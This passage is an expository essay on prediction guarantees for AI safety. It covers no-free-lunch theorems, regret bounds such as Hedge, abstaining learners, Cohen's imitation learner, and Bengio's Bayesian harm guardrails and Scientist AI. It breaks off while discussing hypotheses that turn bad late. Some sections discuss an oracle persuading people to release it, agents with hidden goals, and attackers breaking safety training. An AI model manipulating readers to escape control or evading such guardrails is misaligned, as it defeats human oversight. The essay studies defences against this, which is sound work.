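The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, compare all learning methods across all possible worlds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with three bowls of oatmeal. Each morning someone guesses whether the day's bowl will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier ones were. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible methods of guessing. Every method is right all three times in one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in three, and wrong every time in one, because a method and a list of its hits and misses together determine the history, so each list occurs exactly once. Every method's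 average error across the histories is therefore one half. The general theorem says the same of questions outside the training data if every possible set of correct answers to them is equally likely. Every method then has an expected error of one half on those questions.

Wolpert concluded that all learning methods are equivalent, and that cross-validation, which picks the candidate that does best on held-out data, is no more justified than picking the one that does worst. Some philosophers have read this as a stronger version of David Hume's argument that nothing justifies induction.

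The theorem's weak point is its assumption that all histories are equally likely. Under that assumption, after a thousand tasty breakfasts the next one still has only a 50% chance of being tasty, because equally many histories continue each way. The past then carries no information about the future, so unsurprisingly no method can learn. Wolpert replied that people who use a method must show that the real distribution favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer, convincingly, that Wolpert must first justify his own distribution.

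Without that distribution, we can still make the weaker claim that every method that uses only data does badly in some situation where another method does well. The diagonal argument already showed this for computable predictors. Belot adds that each method fails on vastly more sequences than it succeeds on. If a method is right about a sequence from some bit onwards, the bits before that point determine the rest. A method can therefore learn at most one sequence for each finite string, which makes countably many, while there are uncountably many infinite sequences. But this shows that bad worlds are likely only if we weigh worlds by counting them, which again needs a justification.

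Hume argued that logic can't show that induction will work, and that experience can't show it without using induction. The theorems support only the first claim, so they don't rule out a justification of induction that goes beyond mathematics. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply to the sceptic that most standard methods need not only data but also a model, which is a set of hypotheses that somebody chooses for the task. Learning theory can prove that such a method does well relative to its model. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) similarly defends a preference for simple hypotheses, but only relative to a model. The choice of model still needs reasons, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that these may rest on further assumptions without end.

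Alignment researchers disagree about what the theorems mean for worst-case standards. Some say such standards are usually impossible to meet. Others say they are trivial, because if every method is equally bad in its worst world, every method is worst-case optimal. Methods that make yes/no guesses about the oatmeal are in fact equally bad in the worst case, since each has a history where it is always wrong.

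Using probabilities and the Brier score breaks the tie, but the result is no more useful. A constant forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and any other predictor scores worse in some history. An opponent can wait until the predictor first departs from 50%, then choose the bit it gave the lower probability, at that step and every later one. The predictor then scores worse than 0.25 at the first departure and no better than 0.25 at any other step. The predictor with the best worst-case score over all worlds is therefore the one that always forecasts 50% and never learns.

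The standard becomes useful once it covers fewer worlds. If the only possible sequences are 1111… and 0101…, the majority predictor can keep making mistakes forever, but a predictor that guesses 1 first and then follows whichever sequence matches the first digit makes at most one mistake. Alternatively, we can keep all the worlds and require only low regret.

### When the answer changes the outcome

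The diagonal sequence requires someone to run a copy of the predictor, but people who hear a forecast before they act can make it wrong without one. Suppose a city announces each morning whether a bridge will be jammed. If it announces a jam, so many drivers take the tunnel that the bridge stays clear. If it announces no jam, they all take the bridge and it jams. Neither announcement can be correct, even if the predictor knows exactly how drivers will react to each one.

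The city may still be able to announce a correct probability. Let g(p) be the chance of a jam when the city announces p. An announcement is correct if it is a fixed point, a number with g(p) = p. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in an article on election forecasts, argued that such a point exists if people's reactions change continuously with the forecast. For a single probability, this is true because g(p) − p is at least 0 when p is 0 and at most 0 when p is 1, so if it changes continuously, it must equal 0 for some p from 0 to 1. For instance, if g(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p, an announcement of 50% is correct.

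The result depends on continuity. If drivers respond only to whether the forecast is at least 50%, the chance of a jam might drop from 90% to 10% when the forecast reaches 50%, and then no forecast is correct. Oakes's rule for the weather has no fixed point because it has the same kind of jump. Randomizing the forecast doesn't help here, because the drivers react to the number they hear.

A question can also have more than one correct answer when the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose a forecast of 5% that a bank will fail keeps depositors calm, and the bank then has a 5% chance of failing, while a forecast of 95% starts a run that gives it a 95% chance of failing. Both forecasts are correct, and both have an expected Brier score of 0.0475, so scoring the predictor for accuracy does not favor the forecast that would probably save the bank.

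Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose scoring an oracle, an AI system that does nothing but answer questions, only on answers that nobody reads. They assume the worst case, in which the oracle is extremely capable and some answer would persuade people to release it. In their design, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later compares it with what happened. The oracle earns a reward only in those cases, so it does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody saw its answer, and gains nothing by influencing readers.

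One experiment tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 without a forecast, publishing a forecast of 6 would raise its profit to 7.8. The correct forecast to publish is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on unpublished forecasts but not on published ones.

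The proposal gives up accuracy about the world in which people read the answer. It also works only for questions that an automatic system can score without being manipulated. It fails if people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first may then forecast a world that the second has influenced. Under the continuous rule above, the unread forecast for the bridge would be a 90% chance of a jam. Publishing it would make it wrong, but the city could still learn from it that a warning was worth giving.

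## Guarantees relative to the best of a set of predictors

No predictor can be right in every possible world, but in every world a predictor can do almost as well as the best of a chosen set of predictors. Learning theorists call this problem prediction with expert advice. An "expert" is any predictor, such as a program, a person or the rule "the same as yesterday", and the N experts together form the comparison class. For each question the experts give their answers, the predictor sees them and gives its own, and then the correct answer arrives. After T questions the predictor's regret is

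$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(f_t, y_t) - \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(f_{i,t}, y_t),$$

where $f_t$ is the predictor's answer to question t, $f_{i,t}$ is expert i's answer and $y_t$ is the correct one. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997), in *How to Use Expert Advice*, make no assumptions about where the correct answers come from, so an opponent may choose them. A bound on regret is therefore a worst-case guarantee over worlds, although it only limits a total over questions.

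### When one expert is always right

Suppose that one expert never makes a mistake, but nobody knows which one. This is a form of realizability. The predictor can then follow the majority of the experts that have been right every time so far. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining experts are wrong and drop out, so after m mistakes at most N/2ᵐ remain. The perfect expert always remains, so N/2ᵐ is at least 1, and

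$$m \le \log_2 N.$$

With 2²⁰ experts (about a million), the predictor makes at most 20 mistakes, however many questions it answers. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) proves this bound for the method, often called "halving", and shows that no other method can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

To see why, suppose the experts cover all 2²⁰ possible patterns of answers to 20 yes-or-no questions. An opponent can contradict a predictor 20 times in a row, and one expert will still have been right every time. This is the diagonal construction again, but here it stops working after 20 questions, because only one expert is still without a mistake and the predictor can copy it from then on.

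The bound doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen. If all the experts agree on the first 900,000 questions, none of them drops out, and all 20 mistakes may still lie ahead. The predictor can only be wrong when the remaining experts disagree, which would be a natural time for it to abstain if it were allowed to. Halving also depends on there being a perfect expert, because once every expert has made a mistake, none is left to follow.

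### Mixing the experts' probabilities

If the experts give probabilities, the predictor can use a weighted average of those probabilities, and no expert has to be perfect. Each of the N experts starts with weight 1/N. After each outcome, the predictor updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each expert's weight by the probability that the expert gave to what happened and then rescaling the weights to add up to 1.

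Suppose one expert forecasts an 80% chance of rain every day and another forecasts 40%. On the first day, the mixture forecasts 60%. If it rains, the experts' weights become 2/3 and 1/3, and the mixture's second forecast is 67%. The mixture therefore gives two wet days a joint probability of 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, which is the average of the experts' joint probabilities, 0.64 and 0.16.

This holds for sequences of any length. The probability ξ(x) that the mixture gives to a whole sequence x is the average of the experts' probabilities ρᵢ(x), so it can't be less than 1/N times the best expert's:

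$$\xi(x) = \frac1N \sum_i \rho_i(x) \ \ge\ \frac{1}{N}\,\rho_{\text{best}}(x).$$

Taking minus the natural logarithm of both sides turns the probabilities into total log losses:

$$-\ln \xi(x) \ \le\ -\ln \rho_{\text{best}}(x) + \ln N.$$

With 2²⁰ experts, the mixture's total log loss is thus at most 13.9 more than the best expert's on every sequence of any length. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives the same derivation for unequal starting weights, where ln(1/w) replaces ln N in the bound for an expert with weight w. In *Worst-Case Bounds for the Logarithmic Loss of Predictors*, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2001) note that regret under log loss corresponds closely to the wasted length of a code. An excess of 13.9 nats is 20 bits, which is the length needed to write down the best expert's index before using its forecasts to compress the data.

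If some expert gives every actual outcome a probability of 1, the mixture's total loss is at most 13.9. The mixture loses at least 0.69 each time it gives the truth less than 50%, so this happens at most 20 times, which matches the halving bound. But the mixture can incur the entire 13.9 on one question. If all the experts have been certain and right so far, and only one predicts the next outcome while the others rule it out, the mixture gives that outcome a probability of one in 1,048,576.

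### Counting errors when no expert is perfect

Some losses don't allow a constant bound. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, explains the difference through a property called mixability. A loss is mixable if, for any weighted group of experts, some single forecast does at least as well as a certain exponential average of their losses, whatever the outcome. Log loss and the Brier score are mixable, but the absolute loss isn't. If a predictor answers yes or no at random with stated probabilities, its absolute loss is its chance of a wrong answer, so bounding the number of errors needs a different method.

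The standard algorithm is Hedge. For each question, it picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to the expert's weight, and gives that expert's answer. It then multiplies each wrong expert's weight by $e^{-\eta}$, where η is a small number called the learning rate.

The proof follows the total weight W, which starts at 1. If the best expert makes L* errors, its weight at the end is $e^{-\eta L^*}/N$, and W can't be smaller than that. On a question where the experts that are wrong hold a share p of the weight, Hedge errs with probability p, and W shrinks by the factor

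$$1 - p\,(1-e^{-\eta}) \ \le\ e^{-\eta p + \eta^2/8}.$$

Multiplying these factors over T questions, and writing L for Hedge's expected number of errors, gives

$$L - L^* \ \le\ \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The first term is the cost of finding the best expert slowly, and the second is the cost of reacting too strongly to individual errors. They are equal when η = √(8 ln N / T), and the bound is then

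$$L - L^* \ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{T}{2} \ln N}.$$

*Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits this result to Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire. (A simpler analysis in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) has ηT/2 as the second term, which doubles the final bound.)

For a million questions and 2²⁰ experts, η is about 0.0105, so each error reduces an expert's weight by about 1%. The bound is 2,633 more errors than the best expert makes, or 0.26% of the questions. With 100 million questions, the difference would be about 26,300 errors, or 0.026%.

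*On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) reports that no algorithm can improve on the growth rate √(T ln N) in the worst case. For example, if the answers and the experts' guesses are all fair coin tosses, every predictor makes 500,000 errors in a million questions on average. But the luckiest of 2²⁰ experts will make about 2,400 fewer, and nobody can tell beforehand which one it will be. Most of the 2,633-error allowance therefore covers the luckiest expert's lead, and in easier worlds the regret can be far smaller.

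The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses guarantees of this kind to justify induction. As described in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025), a method that learns from the errors of all available methods can make its regret per question approach zero in the long run, even in the worst case. This avoids part of Hume's problem, because the proof doesn't require the future to resemble the past. But it only justifies relying on the best method available, and if every expert is wrong half the time, Hedge may be too.

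The bound also doesn't restrict which questions the extra errors fall on. If 1,000 of the million questions matter greatly and the best expert gets them all right, Hedge could get all 1,000 wrong and still be well within the bound of 2,633 extra errors.

### Competing with every computable hypothesis

Nothing in the log-loss proof requires a finite set of experts, as long as their starting weights add up to no more than 1. Solomonoff's mixture uses every computable probability rule as an expert. A rule whose shortest program has K bits gets a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so the mixture's total log loss exceeds that rule's by at most K ln 2 on every sequence. If the rule really does generate the data, Solomonoff's bound limits how far the mixture's probabilities can stray from the true ones in total. For yes/no questions it is

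$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[(\xi_t - \mu_t)^2\big] \ \le\ \frac{K \ln 2}{2},$$

where $\xi_t$ is the mixture's probability of "yes" and $\mu_t$ is the true one. For a rule of 1,000 bits, the right side is 347, for an endless sequence of questions. The expected number of forecasts that are off by more than 10 percentage points is therefore at most about 35,000, though they may come at any time. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, proves related results for mixtures over any class that contains the true distribution.

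No program can compute this mixture, because its weights depend on which programs will go on to produce more output. The diagonal argument means that a computable predictor has to compete with a smaller class. Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, shows that this class can still be very large. It contains all primitive-recursive forecasters, which are programs that set the number of repetitions of each loop before the loop starts. Every such program finishes, so another program can list them all and run any of them without running forever. The class includes every predictor with a finite memory and many with growing memories.

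Leshem's predictor is a version of Hedge that lets the experts in gradually. Expert number e, counting from 0, joins after 2ᵉ − 1 questions with a starting weight of 1/((e+1)(e+2)), and the learning rate falls as the sequence gets longer. For every expert and every sequence, the regret after T questions is at most

$$2^e + C\sqrt{T}\,\big(1+\ln(e+2)\big)$$

for some constant C. Regret per question therefore tends to zero against each expert, and if a primitive-recursive program generates the answers, the predictor's error rate tends to zero.

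The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful, though. Leshem's more explicit form of the bound allows about 4,900 more errors than expert 10 over the first million questions, but about 529,000 more than expert 19. Expert 20 hasn't joined by then, and expert 100 joins only after about 10³⁰ questions, so a good forecaster with a high number doesn't help in any realistic time. Leshem also warns that primitive-recursive programs can have astronomical running times, and notes that the same construction works for narrower classes, such as programs with a fixed time limit, though the guarantee then covers only that class.

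### Credit for trivial questions

In 2015 Paul Christiano raised a different objection to such guarantees in *Online guarantees and AI control*. Regret adds up the errors on all questions, so a predictor can offset wrong answers to the questions that matter by doing well on trivial details, and still meet its guarantee.

This can happen to Hedge itself. Suppose a water company asks a million yes/no questions. Of these, 990,000 are about whether a household's meter will show more use than the day before, and 10,000, spread evenly among the others, are about whether a water sample is safe to drink. Two of the 2²⁰ experts are worth following, and the rest guess at random.

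| | Wrong on meters | Wrong on safety | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 28% (277,200) | all 10,000 | 287,200 |
| Expert B | 30% (297,000) | none | 297,000 |

Expert A answers every safety question backwards, perhaps because of a mistake in how it codes the answers, but it makes 9,800 fewer errors than B in total. After 100,000 questions, Hedge gives A about 30,000 times as much weight as B, and from then on Hedge gets practically every safety question wrong. Hedge's guarantee still holds. Even a predictor that copied A would have zero regret, so someone looking only at the regret would not notice the problem.

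Christiano repairs this by also comparing the predictor with simple modifications of itself. One modification gives B's answers to the safety questions and leaves all the other answers unchanged. A predictor that copied A would have a regret of 10,000 relative to this modification, so a predictor with low regret against all simple modifications couldn't copy A.

Hedge can compete with modified versions of itself, even though they change whenever it does. It uses a method that Leshem applies to experts that haven't joined yet. The modification "B on safety questions" counts as an expert that is inactive on all other questions. While the expert is inactive, Hedge ignores its answers and assigns it the same loss as Hedge's own, so their losses can differ only on safety questions. The proof of the Hedge bound still works, with the number of modifications in place of N.

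Suppose there are 2²⁰ topics, each defined by a simple rule, and any of the 2²⁰ experts may take over any topic. That makes 2⁴⁰ modifications, but the bound rises only from 2,633 to 3,723. On the safety questions, Hedge would make at most 3,723 errors instead of nearly 10,000. If the company knows in advance that water safety is what matters, it can run a separate copy of Hedge on those 10,000 questions, which lowers the bound to 263 errors. Halving would make at most 20, because B happens to be perfect on this topic. Counting each safety error as 1,000 ordinary ones would also help, since B would then have by far the lower total.

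So the repair works when the important questions are numerous and a simple rule can pick them out beforehand, and it becomes weaker as they become rarer. For a topic with 1,000 questions, a separate copy of Hedge has a bound of 83 errors, and for a topic with fewer than seven, the bound is larger than the number of questions. No algorithm can fix this completely. If two experts disagree about the only question of its kind, one of them is right, but any predictor has at least an even chance of being wrong under one of the two possible answers.

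The repair also doesn't fix the predictor with the 40-bit code. A simple modification would make this predictor perfect: reversing its answers whenever the bits match the code. But a million random questions will almost certainly not include the code, so the original and modified versions will have identical records, and the original will have zero regret relative to the modified version. If an opponent then asks a question containing the code, the original gets it wrong and its regret rises by 1.

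Computation is another obstacle, because Hedge would have to track over a trillion weights for the 2⁴⁰ modifications in the example, and more for any richer set. The modifications are also limited to answers that some expert has. If every expert is wrong about water safety, a predictor can have low regret against all of them and still be wrong about it every time.

### Questions whose answers never arrive

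All these methods change their weights after receiving the correct answer, but in many applications they receive it for only some questions. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi's foreword to Orabona's book mentions a spam filter that gets user feedback only on emails that reach the inbox. If the filter wrongly discards every message from a particular bank, users don't see the messages and so don't report the error, and the filter's weights don't change.

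No useful regret bound is possible for questions whose answers never arrive. Suppose two experts agree on every question with a known answer and disagree on H others. In one world the first expert is right about all H, and in another the second is. The predictor gets the same feedback in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Its expected errors on the H questions add up to H across the two worlds, so in at least one world it makes H/2 or more, while one of the experts makes none. The regret therefore grows in proportion to H, however much the predictor has learned from the other questions.

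Questions about what would have happened under a plan nobody carried out are like this, and so are questions about a disaster nobody would survive to report. A predictor may well answer them correctly if what it has learned elsewhere carries over, but that is an assumption about the world that the regret bound doesn't justify.

Checking a random sample of questions is enough to get a guarantee if every question has a chance of being in the sample. Suppose the company checks each answer with probability 1% and counts each error it finds as 100 errors. The counts are then right on average, and the same style of proof gives a bound of about 53,000 errors for a million questions and 2²⁰ experts, which is 20 times the bound with full feedback. Random checks don't help with questions whose answers nobody can find out.

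Spelda and Stritecky apply mistake bounds to language models that receive restricted requests, such as those for help with something harmful. They treat a response as a series of yes/no decisions about whether each candidate token (a word or piece of a word) belongs in it. The experts are the possible safe responses. They assume realizability on the grounds that training has made the model able to produce the safest response.

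The best possible mistake bound is then the Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on any predictor while at least one expert remains consistent with all the answers. It is never more than log₂ N, but it can be much smaller. For example, if each of 2²⁰ experts says "yes" to one question of its own and "no" to everything else, log₂ N is 20, but the dimension is 1, because the first question whose answer is "yes" identifies the right expert.

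Pasin Manurangsi and Aviad Rubinstein proved that no efficient algorithm can approximate the Littlestone dimension to within a constant factor, if a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems is true. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that developers may be unable to predict how many mistakes a model will make on restricted requests. They see an advantage in this, because attackers who can't see the safe responses face the same difficulty when they try to break the model's training in a predictable way.

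The hardness result is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because it shows only that no efficient algorithm works for every class of responses, and the class for a particular model could be easy. The simple bound log₂ N also still holds, so a predictor that uses halving makes at most 20 mistakes when there are 2²⁰ safe responses. A more serious problem is the need for feedback. After each token, the optimal algorithm that Spelda and Stritecky describe discards all the candidate responses that disagree with the safest one about that token, so somebody has to supply the correct decision every time. A language model in use gets no such corrections while it writes, so even an exact value of the Littlestone dimension wouldn't limit the number of mistakes in its response.

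## Predictors that decline to answer when their hypotheses disagree

A halving predictor that declines to answer whenever its remaining hypotheses disagree is never wrong, as long as one of the hypotheses is true. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a standard for learning algorithms based on this idea, called KWIK. A KWIK learner must either answer accurately or return "I don't know", and it may abstain only a limited number of times. An opponent may choose the questions and decide which hypothesis is true. The learner receives the correct answer only when it abstains.

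### What it costs never to be wrong

Suppose there are N hypotheses, each of which gives a definite answer to every question, and one of them is always right. If all the remaining hypotheses agree, the predictor gives their answer. Otherwise it abstains, receives the correct answer and discards every hypothesis that got it wrong.

The predictor never discards the true hypothesis, so a unanimous answer is correct and the predictor makes no errors. Each time it abstains, at least one of the disagreeing hypotheses is wrong and gets discarded. At most N − 1 of the N hypotheses can be discarded, so the predictor abstains at most N − 1 times.

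With 1,000 hypotheses, a predictor that abstains whenever they disagree may abstain 999 times, while halving makes at most 9 mistakes. This is because an abstention may remove only one hypothesis, while each halving mistake removes at least half of them. For example, suppose hypothesis i answers "yes" to question i and "no" to everything else, and hypothesis 1,000 is true. If asked questions 1 to 999, the predictor would abstain on all of them, while halving would get at least 998 right.

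Sometimes the bound on abstentions is small. In an example from Li and colleagues, a bar has one patron who starts fights and another who prevents them, and the predictor must say whether a given group will fight. With 20 patrons there are over a million possible groups but only 380 hypotheses about who those two patrons are, so the predictor abstains at most 379 times. For other classes of hypotheses, the bound is enormous. If the rule is that some unknown subset of n conditions must all hold, a learner that guesses can make at most n + 1 mistakes, but one that never errs may have to abstain a number of times that grows like 2^(n/2). For 100 conditions, this is on the order of 10¹⁵.

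A predictor may have to abstain many times to exclude rare failures, as the 40-bit code illustrates. Suppose the predictor has one hypothesis that reverses no answers and, for each possible code, one that reverses the usual answers to questions containing that code. The hypotheses then disagree on every question with a new 40-bit pattern. After a billion questions, the predictor would still abstain on 99.9% of random ones, and it might need about 1.1 trillion abstentions in total.

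Randomness also increases the number of abstentions, because a single observation no longer refutes a hypothesis. The KWIK method abstains 185 times to estimate a coin's chance of heads to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 18,400 times to get within one percentage point.

### Asking a demonstrator for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give a Bayesian version for random processes. Their predictor is an imitator, which predicts what a human demonstrator would do and then does it, in a world that never restarts. Each hypothesis assigns probabilities to the demonstrator's next action, given everything that has happened so far. At each step the imitator does the following:

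1. It updates the hypotheses' weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. It ranks the hypotheses by weight, and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives, and takes the action with that probability.
4. With whatever probability is left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

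Suppose α is 0.05 and three hypotheses about a driver have weights of 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01. The imitator drops the last one, because 0.01 is less than 0.05 times the total weight. If one of the remaining hypotheses gives braking 90% and coasting 10%, and the other gives braking 60% and coasting 40%, the imitator brakes with probability 60%, coasts with probability 10% and asks with probability 30%.

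As long as the imitator keeps the true hypothesis, it never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. It might lose the truth if the data happen to be misleading. Let w be the truth's starting weight, μ(x) the probability that the truth gives to the data x, and ξ(x) the weighted average of all the hypotheses' probabilities. Bayes' rule changes the truth's weight to wμ(x)/ξ(x). This falls below δw only if the average gives the data more than 1/δ times the probability that the truth does. Data from the true process do this with probability at most δ, since otherwise the average's probabilities would add up to more than 1. An inequality proved by Jean Ville in 1939 extends the argument to all future times at once. Setting δ = α/w gives

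$$\Pr(\text{the imitator always keeps the truth}) \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{\alpha}{w}.$$

For a tolerated risk of 1% and a truth that starts with a weight of one in a thousand, α is therefore 10⁻⁵.

A small α also makes the imitator keep more hypotheses and ask more often. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and A is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\theta_t^3 \ \le\ \frac{A}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

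Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking shrinks towards zero, although requests may never stop. Reducing the tolerated risk tenfold makes the right side of the inequality 1,000 times larger. The inequality limits the expected number of requests over T steps to T^(2/3) times the cube root of the right side, so the same reduction in risk raises this limit tenfold. With two actions and the numbers above, the right side is 4.8 × 10¹⁹, so the limit is smaller than the number of steps only after 4.8 × 10¹⁹ steps.

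The imitator can do far better than the theorem guarantees. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator had 531,441 hypotheses about how the agent chooses, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. In 32,768 steps, of which about 12,000 called for a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in 20 runs. If the hypotheses start with equal weights, the theorem allows a sum of 2 × 10⁵⁰. But the setup helped the imitator, because the simulated agent was one of the hypotheses and wrong hypotheses about her tastes were easy to expose.

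The probability of an event over a whole run is harder to bound. At each step, the imitator may choose an action itself or ask the demonstrator, who may choose the same action, so a single step can make an action up to twice as likely as under the demonstrator alone. These factors can multiply across steps. Cohen and colleagues prove that sufficiently unlikely events remain unlikely, but their bound shrinks very slowly. Lowering an event's probability under the demonstrator from 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ reduces the bound only by a factor of about eight, and with two actions and α = 10⁻⁵ the bound is still far above 1. The guarantee is much more useful for actions that the demonstrator would never take, because an imitator that keeps the true hypothesis never takes them either.

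### Bounding the probability of harm

The same rule for keeping hypotheses also works for checking actions that another system proposes. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the hypotheses to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. The most pessimistic member's estimate of the risk can't be lower than that member's estimate.

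Their theorem assumes a countable set of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability of harm for every proposed action. The truth must be in the set with a starting weight w above zero, and it must generate the data, which don't have to be independent. If α < δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\Pr(\text{harm} \mid x, \text{truth}) \ \le\ \max_{i\ \text{kept}}\ \Pr(\text{harm} \mid x, \text{hypothesis } i)$$

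at every time and for every proposed action x. This is a worst-case guarantee over actions. A guardrail that rejects every action whose maximum exceeds a threshold C will therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, never let through an action whose true probability of harm exceeds C.

Suppose a hypothesis with 98% of the weight gives an action a 0.1% chance of harm, and another with 2% of the weight gives it a 40% chance. The average is only 0.9%, so a guardrail that uses the average and a threshold of 5% would allow the action. A guardrail that uses the maximum would reject the action if α were 0.01, because both hypotheses would be kept.

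(For independent data from a fixed distribution, it is eventually enough to consult the one hypothesis with the highest product of weight and harm probability. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data this takes.)

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a game with ten slot machines. Each machine has ten known yes/no features, and a hidden list of ten bits determines which features pay. A machine's average payout is the number of paying features it has, with random noise added to each payout. A payout above a threshold blows up the machine and ends the game, so the most profitable machines are the most dangerous. The guardrails started with equal weights on all 1,024 possible lists. A game lasted at most 25 rounds, and the results cover 10,000 games.

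To limit the risk of losing the true hypothesis to 5%, α would have to be below about 0.00005. But with α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α near one, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail based on the average probability of harm, sometimes with fewer explosions and sometimes with more. The experiment therefore doesn't show that taking the maximum is better than averaging when the guardrail allows the agent enough actions to be useful.

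The theorem guarantees nothing in this game when α is above 1/1,024. The estimates were still high enough much more often than the theorem guaranteed, but mostly for the safer actions. For actions with a 50% chance of an explosion, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

Even if the guardrail had the true probabilities, 93% of 25-round games would end in an explosion with a 10% chance of one per action. Keeping the total risk below 1% would require a threshold of about 0.04% per action.

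### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero is trying to build a practical system on related ideas. Its Scientist AI design, which Bengio and others published in 2025, trains a network to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives once all the data are included. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a nontechnical description of the aim, which is to separate understanding of the world from any preference about what happens in it.

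The theorems come from *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's design, most of the training data take the form "this person claimed X" instead of "X", so that users can ask separately how likely X is to be true. Training uses a fixed dataset and never rewards the network for the effects of its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if the network predicts that giving it would raise the risk of harm too much. The guardrail uses the network's single estimate of the risk, which averages over hypotheses, rather than the estimate from the most pessimistic hypothesis.

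The 2026 paper reserves the words "theorem" and "proposition" for results that follow from its definitions and requirements, and uses "claim", "argument" and "assumption" for the rest. Three of the proved results depend on further premises to be of practical use:

| Proved | Assumed or argued |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior treats possible futures alike if swapping them changes neither the past nor the prior | Engineers can design training with the same symmetry |
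| Confident departures from the posterior become rare in use | The network converges to the posterior on the questions people ask |
| The chance that training produces a dangerous network is at most C × R | C and R are small |

In the last row, R is the largest fraction of dangerous networks at any level of training loss, before training has favoured some networks over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous network would be at most one in a million. The inequality is simple algebra, and almost all of the difficulty is in showing that R and C are small. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, by Bengio, argues that networks with goals of their own take up an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. Bengio and colleagues argue that training does not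 favour such networks if it never rewards networks for consequences.

Even with small C and R, this would be an average over the networks that training might produce, not a guarantee for every network of the architecture. The argument also covers only harms that require many coordinated errors. It leaves out mistakes caused by too little data or computation, and a single wrong "yes" about a reactor could easily be one of these. It also leaves out misuse, adversarial questions and the safety of agents that use the predictor.

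In a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio says newer research extends the design to capable agents without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the design would be so reliable in practice, and worry that it will arrive too late because other AI systems are improving so quickly.

### If the truth isn't among the hypotheses

All these guarantees require realizability. Without it, the remaining hypotheses can agree on a wrong answer. In the bar with 20 patrons, suppose the predictor learns that Ann alone causes a fight and that Ann and Carl together don't. The only hypothesis left is that Ann starts fights and Carl prevents them, so the predictor never abstains again. If Bob also starts fights, which no hypothesis allows, it will be wrong about every group that includes Bob but neither Ann nor Carl, which is an eighth of all groups. It won't discover the error, because a KWIK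 learner receives correct answers only when it abstains.

More data may not settle the disagreement between hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues describe a fair coin and a predictor that gives weight to only two hypotheses, that heads has probability p and that heads has probability 1 − p, for some p other than one half. With p = 60%, the predictor puts almost all its weight on 60%, later puts almost all of it on 40%, and keeps switching between the two forever.

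LawZero argues for realizability on the grounds that ordinary language, mathematics and computer code can express every known scientific model. That makes it plausible that a true hypothesis exists, but that hypothesis might have such a long description, and so little starting weight, that the bounds are useless. Cohen and colleagues concede that a model of a human demonstrator will always differ somewhat from the real person. They suggest that a close approximation may be good enough if it makes bad events unlikely, but they don't prove this.

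### Hypotheses that turn bad late

In a forum debate about Cohen's result, critics focused on hypotheses that predict accurately until a chosen moment. Suppose one hypothesis matches the truth exactly for a year and then predicts that the demonstrator will do something disastrous. During that year, no observation can distinguish it from the truth, so the ratio of their weights does not change.

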